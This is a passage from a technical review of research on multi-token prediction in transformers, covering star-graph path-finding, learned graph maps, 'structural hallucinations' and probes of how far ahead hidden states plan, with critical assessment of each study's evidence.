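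For each graph, $D$ was large enough for the predictions made at the start node to reach the goal. Shorter windows of one or two extra tokens still improved on next-token training. Larger graphs were harder, and with seven paths of seven nodes the model did not reach 100% accuracy within 20,000 training steps. With three extra tokens, the module enlarged the model only slightly, from 10.7 to 11.3 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek's design enlarged it to 13.4 million.

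The results for parallel heads conflict. They failed in Ahn and colleagues' comparison on graphs with five paths of five nodes, but Huang and colleagues got 100% with them on the same shape. Zuhri and colleagues also tested this shape, with node labels from a set of 30. In their tests, Meta's and DeepSeek's designs both failed with four heads, although they had more parameters than the next-token model. Only an objective that trains the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens succeeded.

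Parallel heads have solved star graphs in some implementations but not in others, and the construction of the heads could account for part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues used linear heads, which can only read what is already in the trunk's output. Ahn and colleagues gave each head its own transformer block, which can do some of the search itself. A linear head would therefore put more pressure on the trunk to find the later nodes. But Huang and colleagues' model was also nearly twice as large, and none of these comparisons varied only the type of head.

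### Teaching the first step in other ways

If next-token prediction caused the failure, models trained with it should still fail when other parts of the task change. Frydenlund (2024) tested this in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. With the connections in random order, none of the 11 training runs for each graph size succeeded. When each path's connections stayed together and in order, and the start and goal came before the graph, every run succeeded on graphs with two to five paths. The true nodes were still in the input, so the shortcut was still available.

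This success is limited evidence of lookahead, because in the ordered version the model can find the goal in the list and look back a fixed number of places to get the first step, without tracing the path. Frydenlund's results with randomly ordered graphs are more informative. Those models read the whole graph in both directions before writing. With teacher forcing and extra training examples that repeated a graph with different goals, some of them learned the task. The best setting for three paths succeeded in 45% of runs.

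No ordinary language model learned the random-order version in those experiments. But Frydenlund proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution, so the obstacle is learning it.

The 2025 paper got ordinary models to learn it too, on small graphs, with freshly generated examples in every batch. Several separate changes worked:

- hiding some of the true nodes in the input, or replacing them with random ones
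- training on certain trees and testing on star graphs
- naming a random node on the path as the goal, instead of always the last one
- mixing paths of different lengths.

The last two leave the shortcut fully available. On this evidence, Frydenlund argues that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary and that a model needs to train on easier versions of the same search. In the example graph, finding 12 takes one lookup if the goal is 3 and two if the goal is 9. Training on full paths to their ends provides only the three-lookup version.

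I find this diagnosis more convincing than one based on the shortcut alone. It explains why remedies work whether or not they block the shortcut, and why a single extra head succeeds. Bachmann and Nagarajan also blame the loss of intermediate targets. The disagreement is about whether getting those targets back requires giving up standard next-token training, and the experiments show that it doesn't, at least on small graphs.

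Frydenlund goes further and doubts that planning is the hard part at all. In one experiment, models had to begin by listing the first and last node of every path, so they only had to trace each path, not choose between them. They succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the set of first nodes and the set of last nodes, but could not match them up. Tracing a path back to choose its first step is still planning by this report's definition, but the experiment shows that the models failed at working out the later nodes, not at using them to make a choice.

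None of Frydenlund's remedies kept working as the graphs grew, and their success depended heavily on the set-up. Naming a random node as the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed set of examples, 100 possible labels and the question after the graph. This sensitivity makes it less surprising that groups disagree about parallel heads. Frydenlund concludes that the star graph is a poor test for comparing new planning methods. That criticism would also apply to much of the evidence for multi-token prediction.

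### Are later words easier than earlier ones?

Star graphs are unusual because, given only the prompt, the last node is easiest to predict and the first step is hardest. This is why it helps to make a model predict further ahead. In ordinary text, prediction usually gets harder with distance, and Zuhri and colleagues found that losses rose across their 16 heads. An extra head may then mostly learn that many continuations are possible.

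Some natural tasks also need lookahead, though average results can hide this. In the sum 478 + 356, the last digit of the answer depends only on 8 + 6, but the first digit depends on carries from the other columns. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers on three-digit sums and found that teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training. Writing the answer from right to left worked slightly better than teacherless training. Ordinary training failed on the star graph but did teach the model to add, so teacherless training only made learning more efficient here.

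The choice of "an" before "accountant" is an exception in ordinary language. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article depends on the profession, which may be easier to work out than the article itself. The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied had learned to use the coming noun to choose the article, and nothing in those experiments suggests that they needed a special remedy to do so. A possible reason, on Frydenlund's account, is that ordinary text contains this kind of dependency in many forms, some much easier than others, whereas every star graph in Bachmann and Nagarajan's training set was equally hard.

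Longer dependencies may differ. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and is later revealed to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's writer must decide on this secret before writing the betrayal. They conjecture that a next-token model would learn to explain the betrayal from the preceding text, but not to plan the explanation in advance. When writing its own stories, it would produce arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the star-graph failure extends to ordinary text generation.

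## How do models trained this way solve path-finding tasks internally?

On the smallest star graph, a model trained to predict one extra token finds the path by working backwards from the goal. Huang and colleagues showed this in a simplified two-layer transformer, where one can follow every step of the computation. For larger graphs, the evidence comes from attention maps, learned weights and similarities between hidden states. None of the three papers behind this evidence reports changing a hidden state in a trained model to see whether the model would choose a different path.

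### Working backwards in two layers

Suppose a graph has the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0. Two paths leave node 3, and the model has to write 3, 6, 0. The only hard step is choosing 6 over 7. The prompt lists the connections, then the goal, then the start, which makes ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
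| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Token that layer 1 fetches | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The prompt always puts the goal immediately before the start, so position 10, which holds the start, receives the goal, 0. In the second layer, position 10 attends to the matching 0 in the list of connections, which is at position 4, at the end of 6→0. The first layer has already copied the 6 to position 4, so the second layer copies it to position 10, and the model outputs 6.

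This is planning in the full sense, though about the simplest kind, because the model uses the last node of the path to choose the one before it. The circuit ignores the start node, which works because only one connection in the graph leads to the goal.

However, the circuit gets the next step wrong. After 6, the model should write 0, but Huang and colleagues show that it fetches the goal again, finds 6 and writes it a second time. The gradient from this error is nearly zero, so training could hardly correct it. Their claim that the circuit can solve the task perfectly is therefore true only of the hard step.

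### How the extra head trains the first layer

The second layer searches for the goal that the first layer fetches, so neither layer is useful without the other.

In the simplified model, the extra head gets around this because it reads the first layer's output directly. Let $Z$ be the list of tokens, and let $S^{[1]}$ and $S^{[2]}$ hold the share of attention that each position pays to every other position in the two layers. The outputs at position 10 are

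$$f_1 = S^{[2]}_{10}\, S^{[1]} Z, \qquad f_2 = S^{[1]}_{10}\, Z$$

The ordinary head produces $f_1$ and must predict 6, while the extra head produces $f_2$ and must predict 0. Since $f_2$ doesn't contain $S^{[2]}$, the extra head's error trains only the first layer, regardless of the second layer's state. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. It makes the first layer's task very easy, because 0 is always at position 9 and the layer only has to learn to copy the previous token.

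Next-token training starts less well because it initially moves the first layer's attention away from the goal and towards the list of connections. Before training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, so the prediction is a mixture of whatever the first layer fetches. The correct answer, 6, never occurs at position 9 but fills two of the eight places in the list, so moving attention to the list makes 6 more probable. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient has this direction at the start of training.

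But their proof leaves out part of the next-token loss. A next-token model also has to write 0 after 6, and in their set-up the previous position then contains 0. By the same reasoning, this part draws the first layer's attention towards the previous position. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which way the whole next-token loss moves that attention. Their two-layer next-token model did fail in practice, so there is a real obstacle, but the proof may not have identified it.

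The proof that multi-token training succeeds needs strong assumptions too. The first layer's attention may depend only on the distance between positions, and training has two separate phases:

1. Only the extra loss acts, and the first layer's attention converges on the previous position.
2. The first layer stays frozen while the loss for the middle node trains the second layer. This layer learns to search for the goal in the list and to ignore the copy of it at position 9.

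In actual training, all the losses act on all the layers at once. The proof also assumes unlimited training time and covers only graphs of this size.

### Does the mechanism carry over to larger models?

Meta's extra heads sit above the whole trunk, so their gradient passes through every layer, as it does in the larger models Huang and colleagues tested. An extra loss can still reach the early layers fairly directly, because a transformer adds each layer's output to the existing hidden state, but so can the ordinary loss. Strict decoupling is therefore a property of Huang and colleagues' simplified model. They built it that way because, in a trained two-layer model that stores each layer's output separately, the extra head had learned to read the first layer's output.

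The theorem doesn't cover longer paths. On a three-node path, the second token after the start is the goal, which the model can copy from the prompt. On a five-node path, that token is an intermediate node, and finding it takes two lookups back from the goal, so the extra head can no longer train an early layer through copying alone. Frydenlund's explanation, that shorter searches help a model learn longer ones, might still apply.

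Huang and colleagues examined a standard eight-layer transformer that they had trained to predict three tokens at a time on graphs with five paths of five nodes each. They recorded its attention at the point where it chooses the first step, averaged over 544 test graphs and the eight attention heads in each layer. The model attended mostly to the goal, especially in layers 3 and 4. The next-token model, which had failed on new graphs, attended mostly to the start, especially in layers 7 and 8.

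Their claim that these results "perfectly corroborate" the theory is too strong, because any model that solves the task has to use the goal, whether it searches backwards from it or follows all five paths forwards and checks where each one ends. Better evidence for a backward search would be attention moving from the goal to the node before it, then to the one before that, over successive layers. Averaged attention maps could easily hide such a sequence. They also didn't block attention to the goal to see whether the model would then choose the wrong path.

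The comparison would also be more informative with a next-token model that solves the task, such as one that Frydenlund trained on varied graphs. If that model attended to the goal in the same way, the attention pattern would indicate that a model has solved the task, not that it has extra heads.

Backward reasoning doesn't depend on multi-token prediction. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that traces a path from the goal to the root of a tree and then reverses it, writing the nodes one at a time. A lack of depth doesn't explain why extra heads failed in the tests by Zuhri and colleagues, because their models also had eight layers.

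### Learning a map from example paths

In the star-graph task, the prompt lists every connection. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead trained each model on paths through one fixed graph. At test time, the model received only a start and a goal, so it had to store the graph in its parameters. Next-token models are known to be weak at combining such paths. If the training data includes a path from A to B and one from B to C, but none from A to C, they often fail to infer that A leads to C.

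To explain why an extra prediction might help, Zhong and colleagues simplify the transformer to one layer that always attends to the goal. If $i$ is the current node and $j$ the goal, the score for moving to node $k$ is

$$s_1(k) = W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{j,k}$$

Training makes the matrix $W^M$ record which nodes are neighbours, and $W^V$ record which nodes lead to each goal. A good next step scores well on both. A further matrix, the transfer layer $W^T$, turns the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

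$$s_2(k') = \sum_k s_1(k)\, W^T_{k,k'}$$

To predict the second node well, $W^T$ must also record which nodes are neighbours. Suppose one training path runs 1, 3, 5, 9. If the model at node 1 already gives 3 a high probability as the next node but gives 5 too little probability as the node after that, the gradient update raises $W^T_{3,5}$. When the model is trained to predict more tokens ahead, the transfer layer for the $n$-th token comes to approximate the map of nodes $n-1$ steps apart.

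The extra loss $\ell_2$ also trains the trunk, through the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial W^V_{j,k}} = \sum_{i,k'} N_{i,j}\,\big(\hat P_{i,j}(k') - P_{i,j}(k')\big)\, W^T_{k,k'}$$

Here $N_{i,j}$ counts how often the training paths pass through $i$ on the way to $j$ with at least two more nodes to come. $P_{i,j}(k')$ is the share of those cases in which $k'$ comes two steps later, and $\hat P_{i,j}(k')$ is the probability that the model gives $k'$.

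Suppose the training data also contains the connection 4→5, but no path from 4 to 9. At node 1, with 9 as the goal, the model again gives 5 too little probability as the second node. Training then raises $W^V_{9,k}$ for every node $k$ that the transfer layer links to 5. These nodes include 3, which was on the path, and also 4. The model thus correctly learns that 4 leads to 9, even though it never saw an example of this.

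The same error also raises $W^M_{1,4}$, even though there is no connection from 1 to 4. It raises the weight from 1 to every node that could come before 5, whether or not that node can be reached from 1.

Both effects appear in the learned weights. In the simplified model, trained on a graph with 100 nodes, the average weight in $W^V$ was 0.89 for links to a goal that appeared in the training data, 0.31 for true links that didn't appear, and −1.21 for false links. In $W^M$, the false connections that the theory predicts averaged 0.13, compared with 2.57 for real connections and −0.11 for the rest. The harm was therefore much smaller than the benefit.

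These weights are good evidence about the simplified model because it adds them up to compute its scores. For a model with ordinary learned attention, Zhong and colleagues translated the transfer layer into a table of nodes. The average entry was 0.82 for real connections and −0.01 for all others. This shows that the transfer layer had learned which nodes are connected. However, developers discard that layer after training, and the table doesn't show how the trunk chooses its path.

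### Which designs learn the map best

Zhong and colleagues then compared several designs that all wrote the path one node at a time. They also tried adding the embedding of the true next node to the hidden state before the transfer layer, which they call next-token injection. The first four result columns give percentage accuracy on random 100-node graphs, grouped by the number of steps the model must take from the start before it reaches a node that training had shown leading to the goal. The last two give percentage accuracy on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem of rearranging stacked blocks, with 100 or 500 training paths of each length.

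| Training | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more | Blocksworld, 100 | Blocksworld, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 45.6 | 77.9 |
| Two tokens, Meta's design | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 | 42.4 | 76.3 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek's design | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 | 51.3 | 80.2 |
| Injection, linear transfer layer | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 80.0 |
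| Injection, six-layer transformer as transfer layer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 85.7 |

Meta's design did better than next-token training on the pairs that require the most combining and slightly worse on the others. When predicting three tokens, it also did worse on the two-step pairs, scoring 62.2%. In Blocksworld, it did worse than next-token training at all five training set sizes, with either two or three predicted tokens. But the comparison may be unfair to Meta's design, because Zhong and colleagues gave each prediction only its own output matrix, whereas Gloeckle and colleagues used whole transformer layers as heads.

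The designs that supply the true next node mostly did better, the reverse of what Ahn and colleagues found on star graphs. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Here the prompt doesn't list the connections, so the module can use node 3 to predict node 5 only if the parameters have stored the connection between them.

The benefit of two-token training depends on the model having enough capacity. On graphs with 300 nodes and hidden states of 120 numbers, two-token training with a plain transfer layer solved 50.1% of the two-step pairs, compared with 56.2% for next-token training. With hidden states of 320 numbers, it solved 57.5%, compared with 55.9% for next-token training.

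The Blocksworld scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of how well the models combine paths, because some of the answers may have been recalled from training. The four-block version has 73 states, so it has at most 5,256 pairs of different states. Zhong and colleagues tested 5,000 paths and don't mention keeping the test pairs out of the training set.

### Do states with the same future become alike?

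The false connection from 1 to 4 was a minor side effect in the 2025 paper. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) focus on this kind of error in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They argue that multi-token training pulls together the hidden states of different histories that lead to the same future, regardless of whether the steps in between are possible.

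If two routes reach the same street corner and have the same destination, a model doesn't need to keep track of which route it took to find the rest of the path. Its hidden states for the two routes should then be similar, which would bring them closer to being belief states.

Their argument follows two hidden states, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that have to predict the same token several steps ahead. During training with the extra loss, the distance between them changes at approximately the rate

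$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert^2 \approx -2\eta\,(h_1-h_2)^\top K S\,(h_1-h_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $K$ describes how updates to the parameters move the hidden states, and $S$ describes how sharply the extra loss responds to them. If the product after the minus sign is positive, the states move closer together.

This derivation makes it plausible that the extra loss pulls the two states together, but it doesn't prove that models end up with belief states. It assumes that the states are already close and that the network behaves almost linearly as its parameters change. It also ignores the next-token loss, which pushes the states apart when their next tokens differ. Even under these assumptions, only a distance weighted by $S$ is guaranteed to shrink, and the ordinary distance could temporarily grow. Finally, two histories can share one later token and still have different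 futures. The result is therefore consistent with the proof in *The Belief State Transformer* that multi-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state.

To measure the effect, Zhong and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on a random graph and on one that resembles a street network, each with 100 nodes. They compared pairs of final-layer hidden states that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. On the random graph, these pairs were more similar than random pairs by 0.03 after next-token training and by 0.21 after two-token training, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

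That is weaker support than it seems, because the tokens in this experiment are moves, such as "+3" for going from node 12 to node 15. Two states can share a move but have different locations and goals. The extra loss directly rewards the final layer for encoding the coming move, so the increase may show only a lookahead representation.

A stricter comparison used states with the same goal and the same next position but different histories. On the street-like graph, the similarity between these states rose from 0.22 with next-token training to 0.32 with four-token training. For states with the same goal but different next positions, it rose only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.12. One would expect this if the model were discarding irrelevant history.

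The results on the random graph fit less well. Among states with the same goal, similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.44 when the next position was the same and from 0.11 to 0.30 when it was different, so the states distinguished positions less clearly than before. Zhong and colleagues call the increases in their control groups minor, but that isn't true here.

### Shortcuts that don't exist

A toy model with five states shows how two-token training can create a false connection. Its training data contains two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token training, the model learns only the connections it has seen. With two-token training, it also strengthens A→D, because D leads to E and the model at A has to predict E two steps ahead. This is the same error as the connection from 1 to 4. Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations.

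Experiments on the six-layer models measured how much probability the model gave to an impossible move that shares a later token with a possible one, as well as the total probability of all legal moves. LSE-MTP is the proposed remedy for these impossible moves.

| Training | Shortcut, random graph | Legal moves, random graph | Shortcut, street-like graph | Legal moves, street-like graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
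| Next-token | 0.003% | 99.5% | 0.002% | 99.8% |
| Four tokens | 0.010% | 98.5% | 0.013% | 98.9% |
| Four tokens with LSE-MTP | 0.006% | 99.0% | 0.008% | 99.4% |

Each shortcut is very unlikely, but the chance of making an illegal move grows over a path. If a model sampled ten moves on the random graph with these average probabilities, the chance of at least one illegal move would be about 5% after next-token training and 14% after four-token training.

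It is less clear that shared futures cause the increase. On the random graph, four-token training made the shortcuts about four times as probable and all illegal moves together about three times as probable. On the street-like graph, the increases were about sixfold and fivefold. The probability of shortcuts rose only slightly more than that of illegal moves in general, so the extra losses could also have left less capacity for predicting the next move. These figures also describe the model's output probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of shortcuts between hidden states.

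### Tying predictions to the true path

The remedy adds two penalties to the multi-token loss $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$. Let $\hat h_{n,k}$ be the vector from which the model at position $n$ predicts the token $k$ places ahead, $u_{n+k}$. With $K$ tokens to predict, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ce}} + \sum_{k=2}^{K}\Big(\lambda_l \lVert \hat h_{n,k} - h_{n+k-1}\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \lVert \hat h_{n,k} - E(u_{n+k})\rVert^2\Big)$$

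averaged over positions. The penalty with weight $\lambda_l$ compares the vector with the hidden state that the model reaches just before the predicted token, after reading the true tokens in between. At A, for example, the predictor of E has to match the state that the model has after actually going through C. The penalty with weight $\lambda_s$ compares it with $E(u_{n+k})$, the embedding of the token it should predict. Zhong and colleagues set both weights to 0.1.

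With four-token prediction, the remedy removed almost 40% of the total shortcut probability on each graph but did not bring it back down to the level seen with next-token prediction. Its effect also depends on its settings. In a second experiment with new graphs and fewer training pairs, raising both weights to 0.3 made shortcuts on the random graph more probable than without the remedy.

The penalty on embeddings was necessary. Without it, and with $\lambda_l$ at 0.3, even states that differed in both goal and position became similar. Their similarity on the random graph was 0.63 for four-token models, compared with 0.09 after standard four-token training. A model can match its future hidden states by making all its hidden states similar. The penalty on embeddings prevents this because embeddings differ from token to token.

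Avoiding shortcuts does not guarantee that a model finds valid paths. In the same experiment, the success rate on unseen problems on the random graph was 91.8% with next-token training, 87.7% with standard four-token training, and only 87.8% with the remedy at weights of 0.1. On the street-like graph, the rates were 96.2%, 95.7% and 97.2%, in the same order.

Zhong and colleagues also trained 12-layer models on shortest routes through Manhattan, using data from taxi rides. When two routes reached the same junction with the same destination, the similarity of their hidden states was 0.69 after next-token training, 0.82 after eight-token training and 0.85 with the remedy. But the models' predictions hardly reflected this similarity. The researchers measured how often a model also assigned a high probability to a continuation of one route when it followed the other. The rates were 10.8%, 11.4%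 and 14.3%, respectively, whereas a model with a correct map would score 100%.

In the experiment closest to an intervention, the models were forced to take random legal turns while writing a route, with a 1% chance at each step. The next-token model still reached its destination by a valid route in 69.2% of trials, the eight-token model in 71.6% and the version with the remedy in 73.3%, each with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. The forced turns change the route the model has to continue without directly editing its hidden states, so the experiment tests how well the model recovers from a detour, not which internal representation it uses to do so.

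## Do hidden states show a longer planning horizon after multi-token training?

Hidden states show a slightly longer planning horizon on some tasks after multi-token training, but not on others. The planning horizon is how far ahead, in tokens, a model's hidden states carry information about its later choices. In the most direct comparison, the differences between next-token and multi-token training were small and changed direction from task to task. Probes on larger models found more information about later tokens after the models were trained to predict those tokens, but only in the last layers, where the extra loss acts most directly. None of these studies tested whether the models use the additional information to choose earlier words.

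### Matched models on two artificial tasks

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues published the comparison at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They trained pairs of transformers with the design of GPT-3 Small, an OpenAI model with about 125 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They trained one model in each pair with next-token prediction and the other with Meta's parallel heads. After training, both models generated text one token at a time with the ordinary next-token head.

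For the first task, they generated four million sentences of 16 to 67 tokens from the rules of an artificial grammar. Nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, as in the syntax of ordinary language. The model read the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and continued it. The multi-token model had four heads.

The second task was path-finding. The prompt listed a graph's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Every graph had two correct paths, such as 1, 11, 8, 2 and 1, 17, 13, 2, and the model could choose either. Each graph also had one or two decoy paths of the same length that ended at a different node, and a few short side branches. Correct paths had four nodes in the short version of the task and six in the long version. The multi-token models had only two heads in this task.

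### Turning hidden states into codes

Before the model writes anything, it computes a hidden state for every prompt token in every layer. For an average grammar prompt, the first 11 layers alone produce 135,168 numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to know how much information these numbers contain about the model's decision states, the final-layer hidden states from which it computes each next token. Such an estimate is unreliable with so many numbers, so they compressed them first.

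They used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An encoder turns the hidden states into one short vector, and a codebook replaces it with the most similar of a fixed set of stored vectors. A decoder then approximately reconstructs the original hidden states from the stored vector. The code is the number of the stored vector. Prompts had 256 possible codes and decision states had 64.

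Let $Z_P$ be the code for the prompt and $Z_\tau$ the code for the decision state $\tau$ tokens after the end of the prompt, so that $Z_0$ belongs to the very next token. By counting how often each pair of codes occurred together, they estimated the mutual information

$$I(Z_P; Z_\tau) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of cases in which the prompt has code $a$ and the decision state has code $b$. The result is zero if the prompt's code reveals nothing about the later decision. They then divided each value by the largest value at any distance:

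$$\mathrm{nMI}(\tau) = \frac{I(Z_P; Z_\tau)}{\max_n I(Z_P; Z_n)}$$

The normalised values describe how quickly the information declines with distance, not how much there is. Suppose one model's prompt code holds 2 bits about the next decision and 0.4 bits about the decision ten tokens later, while a second model's holds 1 bit and 0.3 bits. The normalised values at ten tokens are 0.2 and 0.3. The second model appears to have the longer horizon, although the first has more information at both distances.

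The original values in bits would be no better as a score because they depend on the number of codes. With 64 codes for a decision state, the mutual information cannot exceed 6 bits. The prompt code can hold at most 8 bits, but specifying the four intermediate nodes of a long path takes about 18, so even if a model had worked out the whole path, the code could not show it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from comparisons within the same set-up.

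The compression also loses a lot. A decoder that always output zeros would have a relative error of 1. The errors for prompts were 0.47 in the grammar task, 0.75 on short paths and 0.59 on long ones.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked that the codes are still informative by testing the method on artificial pairs with a known amount of shared information. They drew one of 1,024 labels, drew a second label that matched it with a chosen probability, and represented both with hidden states from a trained model. The codes ranked the amounts of shared information correctly, even when 16 unrelated texts represented each label.

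This supports using the codes for rankings, but it doesn't show that they preserve a plan. The VQ-VAE learns to reconstruct hidden states, so it keeps whatever accounts for most of their variation and could lose a plan that accounts for little of it. Multi-token training might also increase the plan's share of the variation, in which case the codes would keep more information about the plan even if both models' hidden states contained the same amount.

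### How quickly the information declines

In the grammar task, the prompt code was most informative about the next decision. Ten tokens later, the information had fallen to about a fifth of that level. It fell slightly more slowly after multi-token training, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the extra loss doesn't substantially extend the horizon. They also found the rapid decline in a model with over 300 million parameters, but they report this for a single model, not a matched pair.

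In path-finding, the prompt code's information about intermediate nodes did not decline steadily along the path under either training objective. On short paths, the code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. On long paths, it contained information about all four, spread slightly more evenly after multi-token training.

The graphs' structure helps explain the result on short paths. Node 2, the goal, has only two neighbours, one on each correct path, while node 1 has at least four. A single lookup from the goal therefore narrows the last intermediate node to two candidates. This fits the backward search found in small models, but requires only the first step of such a search.

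It is also unclear how much of the measured horizon comes from the model and how much from the task. The hidden states in the first layer probably still reveal which tokens are in the prompt. Without compression, the mutual information would then mainly measure how far the prompt determines the later decision, even if the model had worked out nothing in advance. In the grammar task, the prompt does little to determine distant tokens, whereas a list of connections fully determines both correct paths. This could partly explain the contrast between the tasks. The problem affects the comparison between objectives less, because both models in a pair learned the same task.

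The small number of heads limits what the comparison can show. At the end of a path-finding prompt, the first head predicts node 1 and the second predicts the first intermediate node. Neither head is trained to predict later nodes from that position. In the grammar task, four heads cover only the first four decisions in the curve. A horizon longer than the heads cover would therefore have to be an indirect effect of the extra loss.

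### Information about the path not taken

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether a model that writes one correct path has information about the other. For the graphs that a model solved, they measured how much information the prompt code contained about the unused correct path and divided it by the amount about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the code contained more information about the correct path than about the decoy. The table gives means and standard deviations over several training runs.

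| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |
| Multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |

All four ratios are above 1, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret as awareness of alternative branches. The prompt also contains the decoy's connections, so the ratios reflect more than the availability of the information. The hidden states apparently give more weight to paths that reach the goal.

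However, ordinary next-token training already rewards this. If the training answers use the two correct paths equally often, the best prediction after node 1 gives each path's first node a probability of 0.5. A model has to identify both paths to make that prediction. Any model that has learned the task well should therefore have a ratio above 1, so such a ratio doesn't show that the model compares alternatives before choosing one.

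The drop in the ratio from 7.60 for short paths to 1.45 for long paths is hard to interpret, because some of it could come from a difference in measurement. For short paths, a second VQ-VAE assigned each complete path one of 512 codes. For long paths, the researchers measured the information about each intermediate node separately and took the average.

The ratio is higher with next-token training on short paths and with multi-token training on long ones. Both differences are less than twice the larger standard deviation in their pair, so either could be due to chance. The only large and clear difference in the table is in accuracy on long paths, where the model solved 85% of graphs after multi-token training and 60% after next-token training.

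In both versions of the task, the more accurate model also has the higher ratio. This suggests that the ratio depends on how well a model has learned the task, not directly on the training objective. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest something similar about the long paths. Two pairs of models are too few to establish the pattern. Each model's ratio also comes from the graphs it solved, so the multi-token model's ratio on long paths probably includes harder graphs that the next-token model got wrong. A fairer comparison would use only graphs that both models solved.

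### A modest reduction or no consistent difference?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write in their introduction that multi-token training "modestly reduces purely myopic behavior", but in their conclusion they describe the same result as "no consistent differences" between the two kinds of model.

The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to the horizon curves, which are slightly flatter after multi-token training in the grammar task and on long paths. On long paths, accuracy also differs by 25 percentage points, which could explain the flatter curves there. The curves are similar on short paths, and the ratios for the unused path change direction between the two versions of the task, so "no consistent differences" is the better summary of the whole study.

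The natural-text experiment they describe used only a next-token model, although the conclusion also lists natural text among the settings where they compared the objectives. They trained the eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then divided the text before each prediction into blocks of 16 tokens and measured how informative each block was about the next decision. The most recent block and the last layers were the most informative, but earlier blocks still contributed.

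The paper also concludes, from a further calculation, that most of the recent block's information comes from its last token. But the formula measures how much information the last token adds to the 15 before it, and the conclusion depends on how much those 15 add to the last token. The low value therefore doesn't support the conclusion. In any case, the experiment can't show whether multi-token training changes the planning horizon in ordinary text.

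### Probes on models with over a billion parameters

Lin and colleagues provide a comparison on a larger model, the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. Their method, SEED, trains the last two layers to draft several tokens without running the other 26 again. They split the training text into blocks. Within a block, the two layers receive the plain embeddings of the true tokens so far and can also attend to fully processed information from earlier blocks. They add the drafting loss to the ordinary next-token loss with equal weight.

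To see how SEED changes the hidden states, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model with SEED, using blocks of four tokens, and another with next-token prediction alone. They collected the hidden states after layer 26 at 20,000 positions in solutions to school mathematics problems. They then trained five linear probes to predict the true tokens from these states, one for each distance from one to five tokens ahead. In both runs, which used different random seeds, the probes predicted distant tokens more accurately from the SEED model's states. Lin and colleagues also show probe results for programming and science questions, but they plot all the accuracies as curves without giving the values.

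These results are good evidence of a stronger lookahead representation, but the drafting loss directly rewards that representation. The drafter predicts tokens two to five positions after the last fully processed token before a block, which is nearly the same range that the probes tested. The hidden states after layer 26 are also the input from which the last two layers produce the information that the drafter reads.

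Lin and colleagues also compared the two models layer by layer. The early and middle layers remained very similar, and the largest differences were around layer 26. The extra information may therefore appear late and mainly help the drafter. The last two layers also produce the next-token prediction, so they could use the information for that too, but the probes can't show whether they do.

SEED also differs from standard multi-token prediction. Its drafter, like DeepSeek's module, receives the true intermediate tokens, and the researchers used SEED only to fine-tune an existing model for particular tasks. They left its effect in pretraining to future work.

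The probe comparison by Czinczoll and colleagues is the closest test of this question in pretrained models of this size, and both Meta-style and DeepSeek-style training did better in it. Better next-token prediction can't explain this, because the multi-token models were worse at predicting the next token. But the researchers probed the last layer, which also fed the extra predictors, so the result has the same limitation as SEED's. A stronger test would probe the middle layers, where information about a later word can still affect the model's choice of the next one.

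Training can also increase this information without losses on later tokens. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish et al., 2026) studies models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. Training uses only a next-token loss, applied to the results of early loops as well as the last one. The paper reports that this encourages early hidden states to carry information about several future tokens. Its explanation is that each token has to become predictable as early as possible, so the hidden states of the tokens before it need to be useful sooner.

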